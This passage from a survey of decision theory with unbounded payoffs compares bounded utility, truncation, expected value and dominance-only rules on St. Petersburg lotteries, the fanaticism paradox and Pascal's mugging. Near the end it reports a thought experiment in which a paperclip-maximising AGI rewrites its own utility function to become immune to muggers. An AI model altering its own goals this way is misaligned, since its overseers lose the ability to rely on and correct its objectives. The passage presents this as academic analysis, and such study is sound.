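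The principles do not imply that expected value is right whenever it is finite. Consider a lottery that pays n with probability 2^−n. Its expectation is 2, but every capped mean is below 2, so the capped ranking puts it below a sure 2. To rule this out, we need a further continuity principle, under which a small enough expected difference cannot reverse a strict preference. Goodsell thinks that the natural argument for expected value in such cases relies on the Countable Sure Thing Principle and looks doubtful without it. That weakens the claim that these theories merely extend expected value, since part of the expected value theory they start from is itself an extension.

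Goodsell then considers two symmetry principles. Multiplying all payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, shouldn't change which lottery is better, and reversing all the signs should reverse the ranking. These principles fix the value of the alternating St. Petersburg game, G. With probability 1/2 it pays −2, and otherwise it amounts to playing G again with all payoffs multiplied by −2. Suppose G is better than a sure −1/2. Then −2 times G is worse than a sure 1, so G is worse than an even chance of −2 or 1. That even chance is worth −1/2, which contradicts the assumption. Supposing that G is worse than −1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way, so G is worth exactly −1/2.

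The table compares what the different approaches give. "None" means that the method assigns no value.

| Lottery | Weak expectation | Principal value | Invariant value | Symmetry principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasadena | ln 2 | ln 2 | ln 2 | ln 2, given continuity |
| Cauchy | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aquila | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Symmetrical St. Petersburg | none | none | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating St. Petersburg | none | none | none | −1/2 |

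### Preferring one of two identical lotteries

In 2009 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane found that comparing lotteries by their differences conflicts with treating lotteries with the same distribution alike. Goodsell's version of the proof uses paired tickets, H and T, like those in Lauwers and Vallentyne's objection to dominance. Each is a St. Petersburg game, but a coin toss decides which one pays only 2. A third St. Petersburg ticket, P, always pays half the larger prize, so H and T together pay 2 more than two copies of P.

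Suppose that lotteries with the same distribution are equally good, and that gaining one lottery while giving up an equally good one is worth 0. Then P − H and T − P are both worth 0. Since they are equally good, (P − H) − (T − P) should also be worth 0. But it equals 2P − H − T, which is a sure loss of 2.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane keep the principle about swaps, so an agent with unbounded utility must sometimes prefer one lottery to another with the same distribution. Goodsell's work gives some reason to accept this consequence. He shows that a slightly stronger principle, on which adding the same lottery to both options never changes their ranking, implies both the sure-thing principle and relative expectation for differences with finitely many values.

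Goodsell nevertheless gives up the swap principle, as Meacham does, partly for a practical reason. Two St. Petersburg tickets might use the same coin tosses, except that the second uses a spare coin for the first toss. To subtract one ticket from the other, the agent has to know how the spare coin would have landed if tossed, and whether that depends on how the original coin lands. It seems absurd that the choice between two fair tickets should depend on this. The swap principle is attractive mainly because it holds for finite expectations, whereas it is hard to see what could justify preferring one of two lotteries that offer the same chances of the same payoffs.

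### What the extra verdicts rest on

Dominance alone does not rank the St. Petersburg game above a guaranteed 100. Hájek and Nover do rank it higher, by comparing it with shortened games. Their method adds only risk neutrality about finite gambles to dominance, so a risk-neutral agent can hardly reject that ranking.

The values of 0 and −1/2 in the table also depend on completeness. An agent that may leave lotteries unranked can accept both symmetry principles without ranking the Cauchy distribution against a sure 0. The value of ln 2 for the Pasadena game depends on continuity too. Several methods agree on this value, but they all cut off gains and losses at about the same size, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

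The main drawback of this approach is fanaticism, which already follows from risk neutrality about finite gambles with unbounded payoffs. Heavy tails make it more extreme. If good futures are more likely than bad ones in the Aquila game, any increase in the probability of playing it adds a value that grows like 1/ε as the cut shrinks, and so exceeds every finite amount. Wilkinson accepts that, on this model, the slightest increase in humanity's chance of long-term survival is better than any finite improvement to present lives, however many people it would help.

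## Whether a tiny chance of a vast payoff should win

Wilkinson used risk neutrality to reach that verdict about humanity's survival. An agent that is more cautious about large payoffs might avoid it, but still faces a puzzle that doesn't depend on expectations. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then to swap that for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1%.

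Each of these trades looks too good to refuse. Yet the last ticket seems much worse than the first, because after 50,000 trades it offers 10^50,000 years of life with a probability below one in 10^21, and its holder will almost certainly die that night.

### Timid, reckless or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how good lotteries are must have at least one of three unattractive features:

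- Timidity: sometimes no increase in a payoff, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability. This holds however strictly one defines "slight".
- Recklessness: nearly the same as fanaticism, in that a large enough finite payoff makes any long shot better than any sure payoff.
- Intransitivity: A is sometimes better than B, and B better than C, although A is not better than C.

If a theory is not timid, some larger payoff makes up for a slight drop from certainty, a still larger one makes up for the next slight drop, and finitely many such steps reach any positive probability, however small. If "better than" is transitive, the last lottery in the chain is better than the sure payoff at the start, so the theory is reckless.

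The philosopher Larry Temkin has defended intransitivity at length. But Beckstead and Thomas leave it aside, and none of the four approaches compared here is designed to allow it, so the remaining options are timidity and recklessness.

### Where each rule stops trading

An agent with the bounded utility function x/(x + c) accepts a trade only if its current ticket is for fewer than about 899c years. With c = 100, it takes five trades and stops with a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years. With c = 10^30, it takes 33 trades. Refusing the sixth trade when c = 100 is timid by definition, but it hardly seems disastrous.

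Truncation stops much later. If an agent ignores payoffs with a probability below one in a million, it takes 13,808 trades before it refuses one. By then its ticket has only about a one-in-a-million chance of working, so it has already given up a sure year of life for something close to nothing. Beckstead and Thomas make the general point that no threshold excludes all and only the objectionable long shots, since a probability just above it is hardly less objectionable than one just below. (A cap on payoffs behaves more like a bounded utility function. With a cap of a million years, the agent stops after six trades.)

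| Rule | Trades accepted | Final ticket | What the rule gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded utility, c = 100 | 5 | 100,000 years, 99.5% | a large enough payoff always makes up for a slight fall in probability |
| Truncation at one in a million | 13,808 | 10^13,808 years, about one in a million | the same premise, but only at the threshold |
| Extended expected value | 50,000 | 10^50,000 years, about 2 in 10^22 | a sure good can be worth more than any tiny chance |
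| Dominance-only | any number | any of them | one of any two tickets is better, or they are equally good |

The dominance-only rule does not rank each new ticket against the last, because the new ticket can pay more but is less likely to pay anything. This makes the rule timid by Beckstead and Thomas's definition, which requires only that a theory not rank the new ticket as better.

### What it costs to refuse a trade

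One might defend timidity by saying that a slight fall in the probability of an enormous payoff is still a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a raffle. A ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a win starts a machine that saves 1,000 lives. A modified machine would save 10,000 lives, but would have a 1% chance of malfunctioning and saving only 999. With a second modification, it would save 100,000 normally and 998 if it malfunctioned. After 1,000 modifications, the ticket gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives.

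Each modification looks like a plain improvement, so anyone who prefers the original machine to the last one must reject at least one modification. An agent with bounded utility and a c of one million lives rejects the twelfth. This agent puts more value on saving 989 lives instead of 988 in a malfunction that has a 0.1% chance of happening than on a 9.9% chance of saving 10^15 lives instead of 10^14.

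Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues for favouring the tiny chance from a principle that Goodsell also uses, that multiplying every payoff by the same positive number never changes a ranking. This is hard to reject if payoffs are lives and each life adds the same value however many there are. Suppose that no payoff with a one-in-a-million chance is better than some sure payoff v, but that some payoff with that chance is better than a smaller sure payoff. Scaling up both payoffs until the smaller sure payoff equals v then changes the ranking, which violates the principle. Bounded utility violates the principle in this way.

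Suppose instead that a one-in-a-million chance of a payoff, however large, is never better than a sure payoff, however small. Then there are two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no payoff at the lower one is better than any payoff at the higher one. An agent that ignores tails with probability below one in a million is an example. It doesn't prefer creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below that threshold to creating one life with a probability just above it. The dominance-only rule (without a background) also never ranks a lower chance of a gain above a higher one, but this holds at every probability, so its verdicts don't suddenly change at any threshold.

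### Distant galaxies and ancient Egypt

Refusing a trade also makes an agent's choices depend on events it cannot affect. Suppose option X creates a trillion lives with probability 0.999 and option Y creates a million with probability 0.001, so X is obviously better. Suppose also that a distant galaxy the agent cannot influence contains a million lives in exactly the cases where X would succeed.

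| | Probability 0.999 | Probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 trillion | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 million |
| Distant galaxy | 1 million | 0 |
| X and the galaxy | 1 trillion + 1 million | 0 |
| Y and the galaxy | 1 million | 1 million |

With the galaxy included, the agent must choose between a million lives for certain and a 99.9% chance of more than a trillion. An agent with c = 100 refuses this trade, even though it is more generous than the devil's. That agent therefore picks X in an otherwise empty universe and Y when the galaxy exists. Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid theory has some consequence like this, because we can split up any trade it refuses in the same way.

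Wilkinson places the unaffected lives in ancient Egypt, borrowing an old objection to ranking outcomes by average welfare. It seems absurd that a person choosing between two charities today should first have to find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived. To avoid this, a theory must at least satisfy background independence, which means that adding the same known amount to every payoff never changes a ranking. Bounded utility violates this condition, as the earlier example of the agent in a rich or an empty world showed. The dominance-only rule, extended expected value and the version of truncation that cuts equal tails all satisfy it.

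Wilkinson's further argument against theories that pass but are not fanatical combines stochastic dominance with uncertainty about the background. The agent is now unsure how much value there was in the ancient Indus Valley, which archaeologists know less well than Egypt. As in Tarsney's examples, a wide enough spread of possible background values can make a long shot dominate. If the background uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of a million lives, a one-in-a-million chance of saving 20 million people dominates saving one person for certain.

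An agent that cuts tails at one in 100,000 would save the one person if it knew the exact value of the Indus Valley, whatever that value was. Until it knows, it must prefer the long shot, because cutting tails respects stochastic dominance. It could spend years on archaeology, certain from the start that the research would reverse its preference. Wilkinson finds this even more absurd than letting the choice depend on the facts about Egypt.

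The dominance-only rule has a milder form of the problem. The agent must take the long shot while it is uncertain, but once it knows the answer, whatever that is, it may choose either option. An agent with bounded utility avoids this problem because its expected utility before the research is the average of its expected utilities after it. But it has the other problem, that its choices depend on what actually happened in Egypt.

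Tarsney and Wilkinson draw opposite conclusions from the same mathematical fact. Tarsney thinks background uncertainty gives an agent a good reason to take gambles that it could otherwise decline. Wilkinson thinks it absurd that such uncertainty should make a difference, and concludes that the long shot is better even without it.

### Principles that prove too much

Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, replies that the principles behind both arguments count against fanaticism when stated in full generality. The galaxy argument relies on separability, the principle that adding the same background to two options never changes their ranking, even if the background is uncertain. But separability contradicts dominance if payoffs add up, as the pair of anti-correlated St. Petersburg tickets showed. Anyone who keeps dominance must then accept that distant events sometimes affect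 how options rank.

Russell notes that one could limit separability to lotteries with finitely many outcomes. The limited principle is consistent with dominance and still leads to fanaticism, but it is poorly motivated. If distant events are irrelevant because the agent cannot affect them, they should be just as irrelevant when they have infinitely many possible outcomes.

The Indus Valley argument relies on the principle that if A is not better than B whatever the answer to some question, then A is not better than B. Fanatics violate this principle too, as in the earlier example of swapping one St. Petersburg ticket for another plus 50. The improved ticket dominates the original, but the agent would refuse it after learning its result, whatever that was.

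This makes the charge of absurdity much weaker, since a version of it also applies to a fanatic who respects dominance. The two sides are still not equal, because the fanatic's failures arise only with lotteries like the St. Petersburg game, whereas an agent with bounded utility lets distant facts affect choices between a few finite payoffs.

Russell also describes a way to reject fanaticism while keeping separability in full, which is to give the nearby part of the world one bounded utility function and the distant part another, and add them. What happens far away then never affects a choice about what happens here. But each region's value eventually levels off, so no improvement in a distant galaxy, however vast, could make up for a large enough loss nearby. That is hard to accept for someone who counts every life equally wherever it is. Russell does not claim to know whether fanaticism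 is true, and finds all the consistent views very strange.

Wilkinson responds in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* by limiting separability to backgrounds that are statistically independent of the options. The anti-correlated tickets are no counterexample to this limited version, because their background and options depend on the same coin. The galaxy argument fails for the same reason. But what happened in the Indus Valley is independent of choices made today, and a wide independent background is enough to make the long shot dominate. If the ranking must stay the same when that background is removed, the long shot is also better without it, and fanaticism follows.

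As far as Wilkinson can tell, the restriction makes the argument consistent, but it also makes the premise very strong. Together with dominance, the premise implies almost every verdict of expected value theory, for much the same reason that Pomatto and colleagues could derive the expectation from dominance and additivity. Someone averse to risk will therefore find the premise about as doubtful as the conclusion. Wilkinson sees that the premise needs independent support and considers the infinite version of the sure-thing principle, but that version rules out fanaticism. He then turns to a weaker principle for cases in which every answer leaves the agent with the same two options plus a constant. The Indus Valley case fits this description fairly well, though a critic could suspect that the restriction serves only to exclude the St. Petersburg game.

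### What it costs to accept them all

Recklessness leads to St. Petersburg problems even for an agent that does not calculate expectations. Given any payoff x0, a reckless theory ranks a 1/2 chance of some payoff x1 above x0 for certain, a 1/4 chance of some payoff x2 above x1 for certain, and so on. A lottery that pays x1 with probability 1/2, x2 with probability 1/4 and so on is then better than every payoff it could produce. Beckstead and Thomas consider this a serious objection to recklessness. It seems that a lottery should be better than another if it is better than everything the other could yield, but this would make the lottery better than itself, which is impossible.

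A reckless agent that values an infinite payoff above every finite one must prefer any chance of it, however small, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation at the limits of technology. Infinite value is impossible, and the civilisation is almost certain of this. It can build an excellent finite utopia or keep looking for a way to get infinite value. If it is obsessed with infinity, it will probably devote nearly all its resources to the search, and will continue even as the probability it assigns to success falls, as long as that probability never reaches zero.

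However, an agent that is unsure which theory of value is true may find it hard to avoid recklessness by adopting bounded utility. Suppose that the agent and every theory it takes seriously rank finite lotteries by expected utility. Suppose also that the agent follows the theories whenever they agree, and prefers A to B if some theory ranks A higher and none ranks it lower. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' functions, with positive weights. If one theory's function has no upper bound, neither does the agent's, except in odd cases where theories cancel each other out. This argument uses weaker premises than Baker's similar one, since it does not assume that anyone can compare stakes across theories. Beckstead and Thomas allow that one could read the argument as an objection to this way of handling moral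 uncertainty. It does not apply to an agent that simply follows the theory it finds most probable.

### Why full anti-fanaticism leads to a cycle

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, asks whether an agent could resist long shots completely. Real choices are rarely between a certainty and a tiny chance. For example, a voter's candidate may already have an even chance of winning, and one more vote raises that chance very slightly. Anyone who objects to giving up a sure benefit for a tiny chance of a vast one should presumably also object to giving it up for a tiny increase in a middling chance of the vast one.

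Tarsney therefore considers an anti-fanaticism that covers both. It requires that there be some improvement and some small probability such that the agent always prefers the sure improvement to shifting that much probability, or less, from a worse outcome to a better one. This must hold whatever the two outcomes are, and however probable they were before. Tarsney proves that this is incompatible with three modest assumptions:

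- Acyclicity: no chain of strict preferences leads back to where it began.
- Minimal dominance: the agent prefers a better outcome for certain to a worse one for certain.
- No best or worst outcome: one can always make an outcome a little better or a little worse.

A small version of the proof uses four equally likely states. The sure improvement is 1, and a 25% shift counts as small, which is unrealistic but keeps the table short.

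| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| P1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| P2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| P3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| P4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each step down the table adds 1 in every state and then takes 5 away in one of them. The anti-fanatic prefers the sure gain every time, so it prefers P1 to P0, P2 to P1, P3 to P2 and P4 to P3. But P0 is a sure 5 and P4 is a sure 4, so by minimal dominance it also prefers P0 to P4. Its preferences therefore form a cycle. If only shifts of one in a thousand or less count as small, the same construction works with a thousand states.

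Tarsney thinks acyclicity is the only assumption anyone could plausibly deny, and grants that long cycles are less troubling than short ones. If an agent dismisses only differences below 10^−15, all of its cycles can be at least 10^15 steps long. Tarsney still considers any cycle a very serious problem.

Bounded utility and cutting tails both avoid cyclic preferences, so neither can be anti-fanatical in this full sense. Cutting tails doesn't change how an agent treats middling probabilities, so the agent will give up as much as an expected value maximiser would to lower the risk of human extinction from 50% to very slightly below 50%.

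Bounded utility can be even more sensitive to tiny probabilities than expected value is. Suppose the world is worth 10^12, except for a 1 in 10^20 chance that it will be worth nothing. An agent with c = 100 would rather remove that risk than add a sure 10 to the total, because its utility is already so close to the upper limit that another 10 barely raises it. An expected value maximiser would take the 10, since removing the risk adds only 10^−8 to the expectation.

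Tarsney constructs a fully anti-fanatical rule. It compares two lotteries quantile by quantile and ignores any advantage, however large, that covers too small a range of quantiles. As the theorem requires, the rule ranks some lotteries in a cycle.

This does not establish fanaticism. If one adds completeness and transitivity, the same table yields only a weak version, on which some small shift in probability is sometimes better than a given sure improvement. Bounded utility satisfies this weak version. Tarsney instead recommends incomplete preferences, which do not require an agent to prefer either the long shot or the sure thing.

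*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) identifies a possible drawback of incomplete preferences. It concerns the first of the two principles that Lederman, Spears and Tarsney use against incomparability, which is that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than one of the other's. This principle conflicts with the independence axiom when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough domain. But if every payoff is a number, the principle follows from first-order dominance, so the conflict is not a problem for an agent that leaves only lotteries unranked.

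### Permission at every step

The dominance-only rule fits Tarsney's recommendation and avoids contradiction in both sequences. In the table, P0 dominates P4 even though no option dominates its neighbour. This is consistent because being unranked is not transitive. In the devil's sequence, even the first and last tickets are unranked.

The puzzle began with two judgements, that each trade is an improvement and that the last ticket is worse than the first. Neither follows from the dominance-only rule. The rule therefore removes the paradox about which tickets are better, but it doesn't settle how many trades the dying person should accept, since any number from 0 to 50,000 is permissible. Tarsney suggests that an agent could treat each choice as a new preference and stay consistent with it afterwards. This would stop the agent from moving from P3 to P4, but not from taking all of the devil's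 trades, because no ticket in that sequence dominates another.

If the dying person also faces Methuselah's box, with its scale of 10,000 years, background uncertainty supports the first judgement for the first five trades, each of which dominates refusal. The remaining 49,995 are optional. Background uncertainty never supports the second judgement, because no background can make the sure year dominate a ticket with a higher expectation. The rule therefore supports the view that refusing would not be a mistake, but not the stronger view that ending up with the last ticket would be one.

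### What would settle the matter

Opponents of fanaticism treat the intuition about the last ticket as decisive. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are poor evidence. In one experiment, many people judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on a fingerprint match with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on one with a rate of 1 in a million. This is good evidence that people neglect small chances. But the argument for trading also depends on intuition. The thousand-and-first trade looks attractive because of the difference between 10^1,000 and 10^1,001 years, and nobody has a reliable feel for that difference.

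Appeals to the long run don't settle the question either. Monton argues that a person lives only once, and too briefly for fanatical gambles to pay off on average. Wilkinson answers that many agents make moral choices, so the gambles pay off across all of them. Yet if ten billion people each held the devil's last ticket, the chance that any of them would win is about 2 in a trillion. Wilkinson's answer works only if there are far more decision-makers than that, and he thinks it plausible that the universe contains infinitely many.

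Fanatics find it decisive that events a choice does not affect should not matter to that choice. Their case would benefit most from a reason to accept separability for independent backgrounds that does not presuppose risk neutrality and does not extend to the cases where separability contradicts dominance. If payoffs add up across places, such a reason would count against bounded utility, truncation and the dominance-only rule. A convincing case for the Countable Sure Thing Principle would instead rule out fanaticism, whatever one's intuitions about the devil's tickets. Showing that a rational agent must rank every pair of lotteries would rule out Tarsney's middle position, but it would not settle the choice between bounded utility and fanaticism.

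## Pascal's mugging under each rule

Nobody profits from the devil's trades. In Pascal's mugging someone does, and that person also chooses the numbers.

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for repeated exponentiation. 3↑↑3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of that many 3s, each the exponent of the one below. A fourth arrow repeats the three-arrow operation.

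Yudkowsky used the thought experiment to raise a worry about AI. A person would laugh and walk on, but an AI that calculated the probability of every hypothesis and multiplied it by the stakes might let the threat override everything else, including the fate of the Earth. Yudkowsky had discussed a variant with de Blanc and others in 2006, and had no satisfactory answer.

Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009) replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for a wallet worth one happy day of life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will use them to keep any promise, however generous, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days in exchange for one, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

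A mugging differs from other long shots because the mugger asks for the agent's probability first and then names a payoff large enough to make up for it. The mugger can promise a larger payoff just as easily as a smaller one. In a long shot about the distant future, the size of that future doesn't depend on the agent's doubts about it.

### Should belief fall as the promise grows?

Pascal sensibly begins by giving the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning with 100 livres, but a much lower chance of returning with 20,000. This scepticism protects an agent that maximises expected value and has a wallet worth 1 only if, for every N, the agent's credence that the mugger will deliver N is below 1/N. Bostrom's mugger gets round this defence by asking for a single probability that covers all promises.

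An agent with a universal prior, such as the one used in Solomonoff induction, can't use the defence. Such priors give more probability to hypotheses that short programs can generate, and adding an arrow to 3↑↑↑3 lengthens the program by only a few bits. The same problem arises for any prior with a computable lower bound, by de Blanc's theorem.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that refusing might just as easily save the people, and another replied that people keep their word more often than they would by chance. For the two possibilities to cancel out, their probabilities would have to be exactly equal. If paying brings N with probability 10^−16 and refusing brings it with probability 0.99 × 10^−16, the difference is 10^−18, so any N above 10^18 gives paying an expected gain of more than 1.

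One can instead change the prior. Yudkowsky considers penalising hypotheses that need a lot of computing time or memory, but calls this a hack. Under such a penalty, an agent should suspect that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less memory to compute. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the prior probability of being able to decide the fate of N people should shrink like 1/N, so that the size of the promise cancels out of the calculation. But evidence that favours the mugger's story by a million to one still makes the offer worth about a million lives (before any penalty for the story's complexity), which is more than enough to justify paying five dollars.

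Penalties this steep also make it almost impossible for evidence to change an agent's mind. In a follow-up post, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), a stranger offers to save 10^(10^100) lives for five dollars, then snaps their fingers and produces a giant silhouette. An agent whose prior was below 10^−(10^100) should apparently keep believing that the offer is bogus. To change its mind, it would need evidence that favours the stranger by a factor with a googol digits. A trillion trillion bits of observation can favour one hypothesis over random noise by a factor of at most roughly 2^(10^24), which has only about 3 × 10^23 digits.

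The forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends extreme disbelief anyway, as the most promising way to justify refusing the mugger. It concedes that an agent whose credence falls as the payoff grows could still take some long shots, and that evidence might overcome the prior. Disbelief also works best against claims of magical powers. In the dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future, which everyday actions have a tiny chance of affecting. His argument doesn't depend on his honesty, so it's harder to justify a credence that falls as fast as the stakes rise.

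### One offer

Suppose an agent can give up 1 for a probability p of receiving N. An agent that maximises expected value, or follows any risk-neutral extension of that rule, accepts whenever pN is more than 1.

If an agent has the bounded utility function x/(|x| + c) and a payoff of 0 from refusing, losing 1 lowers its utility by 1/(1 + c), and no prize can raise it by more than 1. It therefore pays only if p is more than 1/(c + 2), however large N is. An agent that ignores outcomes with a probability below t refuses whenever p is below t. Stochastic dominance without background uncertainty never requires payment, because only paying can leave the agent with −1.

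The table gives the probability above which each rule makes the agent pay. To keep the rules comparable, the bounded utility function's c and the Laplace background's scale b are both a billion, and the truncation threshold is one in a billion.

| Rule | N = 1 million | N = 1 billion | N = 10^18 | If p is lower, for N = 10^18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10^−6 | 10^−9 | 10^−18 | refuses |
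| Bounded utility | 1.001 × 10^−6 | 2.0 × 10^−9 | 1.0 × 10^−9 | refuses |
| Truncation | 10^−6 | 10^−9 | 10^−9 | refuses |
| Dominance, no background | never required | never required | never required | may pay |
| Dominance, Laplace background | 1.0005 × 10^−6 | 1.6 × 10^−9 | 1.0 × 10^−9 | may pay |

For a prize of a million, the rules require nearly the same minimum probability of receiving the prize to favor accepting the mugger's offer. For a prize of 10^18, expected value requires only a billionth of the probability that the other rules require.

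The lowest probability at which an agent with bounded utility will pay the mugger depends, like the price of a St. Petersburg ticket, on what the agent already has, and it is very low if the agent's world is already terrible. With c = 100, the agent needs a probability of about 1 in 102 if the total starts at 0, but will pay for a chance of 1 in 20 billion if the total starts at a million below zero.

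### Where the floor comes from

As with the price of the St. Petersburg ticket, paying can dominate with a Laplace background only if it doesn't make very low totals more likely, which means that E[e^(−X/b)] must be 1 or less. Here X, the net result of paying, is −1 with probability 1 − p and N − 1 with probability p, so the condition is

(1 − p)e^(1/b) + p e^(−(N−1)/b) ≤ 1.

Multiplying by e^(−1/b) and rearranging gives

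p ≥ (1 − e^(−1/b)) / (1 − e^(−N/b)).

The denominator is always less than 1, so p must be more than 1 − e^(−1/b), which is about 1/b, whatever the mugger promises. For b = 10^9, this bound is 0.9999999995 × 10^−9, almost exactly one in a billion. For any finite N above 1, the full condition, including the denominator, is also sufficient by the test of Mu and colleagues.

This is close to Tarsney's rule of thumb, which uses the width of the background's middle half instead of b. If that width is a billion, the exact floor for an arbitrarily large prize is 1.39 in a billion with a Laplace background and 1.45 in a billion with a Cauchy one.

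A floor requires only that the agent's credence in the mugger's promise fall below one in a billion and stay there, whereas expected value requires it to keep falling as the promise grows. One in a billion is about 2^−30, so even a universal prior puts most stories that take more than 30 bits to specify below the floor, at least until there is evidence for them.

How safe Bostrom's Pascal would be from the mugger depends on the units. His wallet is worth one happy day, and if he cares about the total number of happy days in the world, his background uncertainty is enormous in those units. If its scale is a billion lives of 70 happy years each, or about 2.6 × 10^13 days, the probability floor is near 4 × 10^−14. His credence of 10^−16 is about 400 times lower, so he may keep the wallet. At a scale of 400 billion such lives he would have to hand it over, and Tarsney thinks our uncertainty might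 well be that large.

### Threats

Now suppose the mugger threatens a loss of N, which the agent believes will follow with probability p if it refuses and not at all if it pays 1. An expected value maximiser again pays whenever pN is more than 1. With a symmetrical background, dominance sets the same floor on p as before, but the floor now comes from the upper tail. Paying multiplies the chance of any very high total by e^(−1/b), while refusing multiplies it by about 1 − p. Paying dominates only if refusing reduces that chance at least as much.

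A utility function that is bounded above but not below, such as 1 − e^(−x/b), can leave an agent open to a mugger's threats even if it blocks promises. With b = 10^9 and a credence of 10^−16 that the mugger will follow through, an agent with this function would never pay 1 for a promised gain, however large, but would pay 1 to avert a threatened loss of about 16 billion. An expected value maximiser with the same credence would pay only if the threatened loss exceeded 10^16. The first agent is easier to threaten because its utility function gives large losses more weight.

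The forum post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* suggests that a threat is easier to deal with than a promise, because an agent can commit in advance to ignoring blackmail and accepting only mutually beneficial trades. But Bostrom's mugger offers what looks like such a trade. The commitment also requires a definition of blackmail, which is difficult to give. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, ask how to distinguish blackmail from a barista's refusal to hand over a coffee until the customer pays.

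They also describe a thought experiment, like Yudkowsky's, in which the victim of the mugging is an artificial general intelligence that cares only about the number of paperclips. An agent claims to control the universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale. The machine would give in even if the probability that the threat is credible were only 10^−12, so it might rewrite its own utility function to become immune.

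The machine may not choose immunity. Miller and colleagues assume that it changes its utility function only if it expects more paperclips as a result. The change helps against muggers who notice it and give up. But the machine might also meet a mugger who carries out the threat anyway, and whom it could otherwise have paid off. If the threatened loss is large enough, even a tiny probability of meeting that mugger outweighs the benefit of deterring all the others.

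### Muggers who know the rule

A mugger can't raise the victim's credence just by claiming a higher probability, but a little evidence may be enough. Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below one in a billion, and its credence in the mugger is one in 10 billion. A conjuring trick that is 11 times more likely if the mugger has powers raises this credence to 1.1 in a billion. The agent, which would have paid nothing before the trick, would now pay any price for a large enough promise.

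The other floors depend on the size of the demand. Dominance requires the agent to pay x only if the probability of the prize is at least 1 − e^(−x/b), so for an arbitrarily large prize, the most it requires the agent to pay is about pb. The trick raises this maximum from 0.1 to 1.1. With bounded utility, the maximum is about pc, which gives the same figures. A mugger can always get something from these agents by asking for little enough, but the amount stays proportional to their credence.

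If the mugger returns the next day with the same story, before the first promise falls due, an expected value maximiser pays again. So does an agent that ignores improbable outcomes, as long as p is above its threshold. An agent with bounded utility refuses, because if the story is true, the first prize already brings it close to maximum utility and a second would add very little. Stochastic dominance doesn't require a second payment either. The two promises succeed or fail together, so paying again makes low totals more likely if the story is false and only raises an already astronomical total if it is true.

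The problem is different when many muggers tell independent stories. If each has a 2 in a billion chance of delivering, an agent that ignores only probabilities below one in a billion must pay them all. After a million payments, the chance that any of the muggers will deliver is 0.2%.

Bundling can also get improbable offers past a probability threshold. An agent that ignores probabilities below one in a billion refuses a single mugger with a chance of one in 10 billion, but pays a bundle of 11 because their combined chance is above the threshold. With a Laplace background and arbitrarily large prizes, bundling makes no difference to dominance. The condition for n muggers is (1 − p)^n × e^(n/b) ≤ 1, which gives the same minimum p for every n. The bounded agent with c = 10^9 also refuses small bundles, but it accepts a bundle of about 6.2 billion muggers because its utility flattens out for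 losses that large.

### Permission to pay

Below the floor, the dominance-only rule lets the agent refuse, but it also lets the agent pay unless refusing dominates paying. With b = 10^9 and a prize of a billion, refusing dominates when p is below about 0.58 in a billion. With a prize of 10^18, the agent may pay even if p is 10^−30, although the expected return is then a trillionth of the price and an expected value maximiser would refuse.

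For anyone building an AI agent, this difference matters most, because a system could avoid every dominated option and still give its resources to each mugger who asked. Whether it does depends on how it chooses among the options that dominance permits.

An agent that chooses by expected value, the obvious method, pays whenever pN is more than 1, just as it would without the dominance rule. If it tosses a fair coin each time instead, it has a 99.9% chance of paying at least once in ten offers. Deciding with a bounded utility function would give it about as much protection as the table shows, but that protection would come from the bound rather than the dominance rule.

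The agent could also leave things as they are unless dominance requires a change. The agent would then refuse every offer below the floor, but also some good gambles whenever the background is narrow. This rule also gives the mugger a reason to take the wallet first and then offer to return it if the agent releases him from his promise, because leaving things as they are would then mean letting him keep it.

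## Whether each rule can be exploited

A money pump exploits an agent through real offers that the agent accepts because of its own preferences, so unlike Pascal's mugging, it does not require the agent to give any credence to an extraordinary story.

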